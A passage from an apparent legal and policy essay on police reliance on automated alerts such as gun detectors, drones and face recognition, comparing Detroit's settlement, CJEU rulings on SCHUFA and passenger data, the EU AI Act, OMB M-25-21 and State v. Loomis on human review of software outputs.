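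The lineup repeated the software's mistake while appearing to confirm its match. The software had searched for people who resembled the thief, so a witness comparing photographs with the same video was likely to choose the person the software had found. Under the settlement, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based only on a face recognition result, or on a lineup that follows directly from one. They need independent evidence connecting the person to the crime before they run a lineup. The city also agreed to train its officers, to audit past cases in which police used the technology to get arrest warrants, and to pay Williams $300,000.

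The settlement binds only Detroit, but a similar rule would suit gun alerts if it allowed for emergencies. A reviewer could confirm a gun from a clear second image within seconds, whereas a detective investigating a store theft has weeks. The Lawyers' Committee also recommends that dispatch systems record cancellations automatically and that dispatchers tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. Either step might have prevented the armed response at Kenwood.

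### Drones that answer alerts

Police often defend automated alerts by arguing that an alert only prompts someone to look, and a tool that is usually wrong can still be worth having if checking is quick and harmless. At Kenwood, three people did check quickly, without disturbing anyone. But the principal and the resource officer then treated the same image as a reason to send armed police, and officers were already pointing guns at a teenager by the time they looked for themselves.

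A drone could make it safer to take a second look at an automated alert, and some police departments already send drones to such alerts. In November 2024, New York's police announced a drone-as-first-responder program for gunshot detector alerts and emergency calls. Flock Safety, whose plate readers are at issue in the Norfolk lawsuit, sells drones that police can send to alerts from its other equipment.

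Many of these flights will find nothing. A 2024 audit by New York City's comptroller found that police confirmed a shooting in only 13% of the gunshot alerts from June 2023. The real share may be higher, because some shootings leave no shell casings or witnesses. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld a car stop that police in Peoria, Illinois, made after a gunshot alert, but it relied on other facts too, including emergency calls and the car's presence near the scene. The judges doubted that a single alert would have been enough.

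Sending a camera is much less intrusive than stopping a person, and a short flight over a public street is probably not a search. But police who rely on the public-area exception in Ohio's drone law or the emergency exception in Florida's still need reasonable suspicion, so an alert that is right 1% of the time should not be enough by itself.

The drone may also carry its own software, such as an experimental gun detector or a license plate reader that could repeat the mistake in *Green*. The Border Patrol's plan for border drones would combine automated launches with automated labels.

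At Kenwood, a drone could have reached the school before the police cars. It was already dark, and a thermal camera might have shown four people sitting calmly, but not what one of them held. The operator could then have told officers that nobody was running or aiming anything. But if software on the drone had also marked the bag as a gun, the officers might have taken the second label as confirmation of the first, even if both programs had been trained on similar pictures and made the same mistake.

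## When a score counts as a decision: the SCHUFA judgment

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating a credit score is itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court rejected the argument of SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that its scores only inform the lenders who decide. Police often say much the same about automated alerts. On the court's reasoning, the law could regulate a gun label from a police drone as well as what officers do about it.

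### A refused loan

A lender refused a loan to a woman the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA groups people with others who have similar characteristics to predict whether they will repay a loan. OQ asked SCHUFA to let her see her data and to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but it treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

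The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act, and OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. The judges there asked the CJEU to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the court divided Article 22 into three conditions and found that the score met all of them:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its introductory notes say that a decision "may include a measure", which the court thought broad enough to cover a score.
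- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's system calculated the score automatically.
- The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

The court's reasoning on the second condition is the least convincing. It looked at how SCHUFA produced the score, not how the bank handled the application, and almost any software output would pass that test. Whether a score counts as a decision therefore depends mostly on the third condition. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the ruling as covering banks whose staff took part in the decision but nearly always followed the score.

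The court's best argument was that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, people would struggle to find out how they had been scored. Under the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". OQ could not have demanded it from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. She could have asked the lender, but a lender generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores. Companies could also avoid Article 22 by having one firm produce the score and another act on it.

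The ruling does not ban credit scores. Article 22 allows automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorizes them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. The safeguards must include the person's right to have a human intervene, to present their side and to contest the decision.

A later case concerned the right to an explanation. An Austrian phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, although her score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

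### Does it apply to the police?

Police who are investigating or preventing crime come under the Law Enforcement Directive, not the GDPR. The EU adopted both laws on the same day, and each member state had to write the directive into its own law. The table compares Article 22 of the GDPR with Article 11 of the directive.

| | GDPR Article 22 | Directive Article 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of decision | Based solely on automated processing | Same |
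| Effect on the person | Legal, or similarly significant | Adverse legal effect, or significant |
| Exceptions | Contract, authorization by law, explicit consent | Authorization by law |
| Minimum safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to give one's side, a right to contest | Human intervention |
| Right to learn the logic | Yes, under Article 15 | Not in the directive's list of access rights |

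Articles 11 and 22 use the same central words, which is a good reason to read "decision" the same way in both. A narrower reading would also let a police department avoid Article 11 by having an officer formally approve every label, just as easily as it would let a bank avoid Article 22.

But the argument about a gap in protection is weaker for the police. A suspect has no express right under the directive to learn the logic of an automated decision, so treating the label as a decision would not supply one. The directive's introductory notes mention an explanation and a right to challenge the decision, but these only guide how courts read the law. When a police force runs its own software, one authority both produces the label and acts on it, whereas SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies. The CJEU did not address policing in OQ's case. A European court could reasonably extend the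 ruling to a label that officers almost always follow, but it would have to supply some of the reasoning itself.

The SCHUFA judgment fits more closely if a private company supplies the label. A shopping center that ran its own gun detector and sent alerts to the police would come under the GDPR for its part of the work. The center would then be in SCHUFA's position and the police in the bank's.

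Article 7 of the directive might do more good than Article 11. When police pass on personal data, they must as far as possible include what the recipient needs to judge whether the data are accurate. If the data turn out to be wrong, they must tell the recipient without delay. At Kenwood High School, nobody told the officers that the gun alert had been cancelled. Article 7 covers that failure whether or not the alert counts as a decision.

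### Five wrong matches out of six

In 2022 the CJEU had already ruled on software that looks for suspects, in a case that the Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains brought over airline passenger data. An EU directive requires airlines to send a national passenger information unit the booking details of everyone who flies between the EU and other countries. Software compares the details with police databases and with preset criteria for suspicious travel. An employee must review each match before the unit may pass it to the police.

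The CJEU cited European Commission figures that show why the review matters. In 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that the software was wrong about at least five out of every six people it matched.

The court did not strike the system down, because the software had found some real suspects. It held that the system's usefulness "essentially depends" on the human check, and it set conditions for that check:

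- The unit may not pass on a match unless the review leaves a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime.
- Reviewers need clear, objective criteria, enough staff and resources, and records of what they did.
- The police must take the reviewer's result into account and, where applicable, prefer it to the software's.
- Passengers must be able to understand how the system works well enough to decide whether to go to court, although they need not see the actual criteria at the administrative stage.

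These conditions are a better model for police labels than the SCHUFA ruling because they specify what a reviewer has to do. They also avoid the argument about whether a match is a decision, since someone has to check it either way. But the court was interpreting a directive that already required individual review, and no such directive exists for gun detectors. A dispatcher may also have only seconds to check a label, whereas a passenger unit can start work before the plane lands.

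The court also barred the units from using self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human involvement. It worried that nobody could tell why such a system had picked someone out. A gun detector that engineers train once and then leave unchanged is different, and a dispatcher can check its label by looking at the picture. The worry applies fully to a label such as "likely to attack", because the picture may contain nothing to check it against.

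### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the software more directly. Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. They also may not run live face recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, a national law must allow it and a judge or an independent authority must approve it, though in an emergency the approval can follow within 24 hours.

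Other police systems count as high-risk and must allow effective human oversight. The police force must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and be able to reject its output or stop it. The Act does not expressly require that they have enough time for this, which analysts using Lavender reportedly lacked. For a face recognition match, two qualified people must each confirm the result before anyone acts on it, but a country can exempt its police if it considers this requirement disproportionate.

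A gun detector may fall outside the high-risk rules. The list of high-risk uses, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, covers identifying people remotely by their faces or bodies. Its law enforcement entries include assessing the risk that a person will offend and profiling people during an investigation. A label on an object in someone's hand does not clearly fit any of these. The European Commission gives the example of software that estimates a person's risk of domestic violence, rather than labelling an object.

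An AI system on the Act's high-risk list can still be exempt from the high-risk rules. The text of Article 6 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya exempts AI that performs "a preparatory task" for an assessment, and the company selling the system is the first to judge whether it qualifies. This exemption is in tension with the SCHUFA ruling, in which the CJEU refused to treat a score as a mere preparatory act. The Act removes most of that tension by denying the exemption to any system that profiles people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) may settle some borderline cases.

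The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever operates them. This exclusion covers an army's targeting software, but it no longer applies if police also use the software to look for burglars.

Most of the high-risk rules are not yet in force. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them for the listed uses, including policing:

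| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The bans on crime prediction and live face recognition described above |
| December 2, 2027 | The high-risk rules for police systems, including human oversight |
| August 2, 2030 | The deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A police force that starts using a high-risk system in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before having to comply, provided the design does not change significantly.

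### American tests

The nearest American equivalent is Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It calls AI "high-impact" when the output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety, as quoted in Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says*. An output can be a principal basis without being the only one, so an agency cannot avoid the rules just by having an employee approve each result. This test is therefore broader than Article 11 read literally, and close to the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling.

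A federal agency must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. People harmed by the AI should be able to get a human review and appeal where appropriate. An agency can waive these requirements but must publicly report the waiver and the reason, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025) explains that agencies must also update a list of their AI uses every year.

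The memorandum exempts national security systems, according to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction*, so it probably doesn't cover Maven. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), the annual lists also leave out AI used within the intelligence agencies. The memorandum would probably cover the Border Patrol's planned drones, which would pick out people to follow, unless the government classed them as a national security system.

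The memorandum does not cover city police because OMB instructs federal agencies, not cities. A person stopped by a federal agency would also struggle to enforce the memorandum in court, because it is an internal directive.

State courts have dealt with a similar question at sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. A program called COMPAS rated him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis could check the answers about himself that the program used but not how it weighed them, because the company that made it kept that secret.

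The Wisconsin Supreme Court let the sentence stand. It ruled that judges may consider such a score but may not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They must give other reasons that support the sentence, and the report containing the score must warn them about its limits. The SCHUFA test depends on how strongly lenders follow scores in practice, whereas *Loomis* relies on judges' own statements that they did not follow the score too closely. That is a much weaker check, because a judge who has seen "high risk" may not know how much it influenced the sentence.

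Recent state laws on police AI mostly deal with paperwork. California's SB 524 and Utah's SB 180, both from 2025, require police to disclose when AI helped write a report and require an officer to vouch for the text. Neither covers a gun label that sends officers to a street. Montana's HB 178, also from 2025, limits how state and local governments use AI and requires a person in a responsible position to review certain AI recommendations and decisions. It could cover a label that leads to a stop, although a two-second glance at the screen might satisfy the review requirement.

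### One label, five tests

In the earlier example of a quarrel outside a shop, officers arrived with guns drawn after a drone's software labelled an object in one man's hand "handgun, 0.87". The caller had not mentioned a gun, so the officers relied heavily on the label. The table applies each of the five tests to the label, although none was written for this situation.

| Test | Is the label a decision? | Who must review it? | Can the man challenge it? |
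|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11, read with SCHUFA | Probably, if officers nearly always act on such labels | A person in the police force, under whatever law authorizes the system | Yes, through a regulator or court, but with no express right to learn the logic |
| Passenger-data ruling, by analogy | No, it is a match that someone must check | A trained reviewer, before officers receive it | Yes, and he must be able to understand how the system works |
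| AI Act, from December 2027 | The Act asks instead whether the software is high-risk, and a gun detector may not be | If it is high-risk, a trained person with authority to reject it | If it is high-risk, he can usually ask for an explanation of its role |
| M-25-21 | Yes in effect, as a principal basis for action | Trained federal staff; nobody if city police fly the drone | By appeal within a federal agency, where appropriate |
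| *Loomis*, by analogy | No, it is information that must not be decisive | The official who acts on it | Yes in court, but perhaps without seeing how the software works |

None of these would bind an American city department, except perhaps *Loomis* at a later sentencing in Wisconsin. A court would apply the Fourth Amendment instead.

The answers under Article 11 and M-25-21 depend on the other evidence. If three callers had described the gun and the label had only matched their accounts, the label would hardly have been a principal basis for a decision.

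### Should labels count as decisions?

The case for treating labels as decisions starts from the fact that officers usually cannot judge how reliable a label is. If the law covers only the officers' conduct, nobody is responsible for the software's error rate or its threshold. Treating the label as a decision puts duties on the people who bought the system and chose its settings. The officer would still be responsible for the stop, just as a lender is still responsible for refusing a loan.

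The most serious objection is delay, because if someone is shooting, people could die during a 30-second wait for a reviewer. But a dispatcher could send officers at once with the message "possible gun, software alert, not yet checked", and most of the review can happen while they are driving. Article 11 would also let a legislature authorize immediate action and guarantee human intervention afterwards, though that would do little for a man whom officers had already held at gunpoint.

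Critics could also object to the time needed to check trivial labels. At San Francisco's rate of about 700 flights a month, software that marked 20 objects per flight would produce 14,000 labels a month, and checking each for 30 seconds would take about 117 hours. The SCHUFA test avoids most of this work, because a label on a parked car doesn't count as a decision if nobody acts on it. A sensible rule would require review before a label leads to a stop, a search or a drawn weapon.

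The SCHUFA test is harder to apply in advance. The Wiesbaden court could say that banks followed low scores in almost all cases, but a police department cannot say how strongly its officers rely on its software unless it records what they did after each alert. It should have to keep such records before it uses the labels to send armed officers.

A more basic objection is that human review may not work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government software. Some ban decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require. People often follow the software's bad advice and override its good advice, and experiments on automation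 bias, including those with simulated drones, support his finding. Green argues that oversight rules can therefore make flawed software look safe, while the employee who approved the result takes the blame for its mistakes.

Reviewers of the passenger-data matches rejected at least five out of six, so they were clearly not approving whatever the software produced. They had a defined task and could compare each match with other records. The figures don't show how many real suspects the reviewers wrongly cleared, and the performance of a unit that checks bookings is a poor guide to how a dispatcher would perform while watching live video. Still, the figures suggest that how a review is designed matters more than whether a policy mentions one.

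Green would still require oversight of the software, but an agency would first have to justify using it at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan. For drones, a city council could require the test suggested earlier for army analysts, which would mix known false labels into dispatchers' ordinary work. If dispatchers failed the test, the council should refuse to let gun labels trigger an armed response, even if the written policy promised human review.
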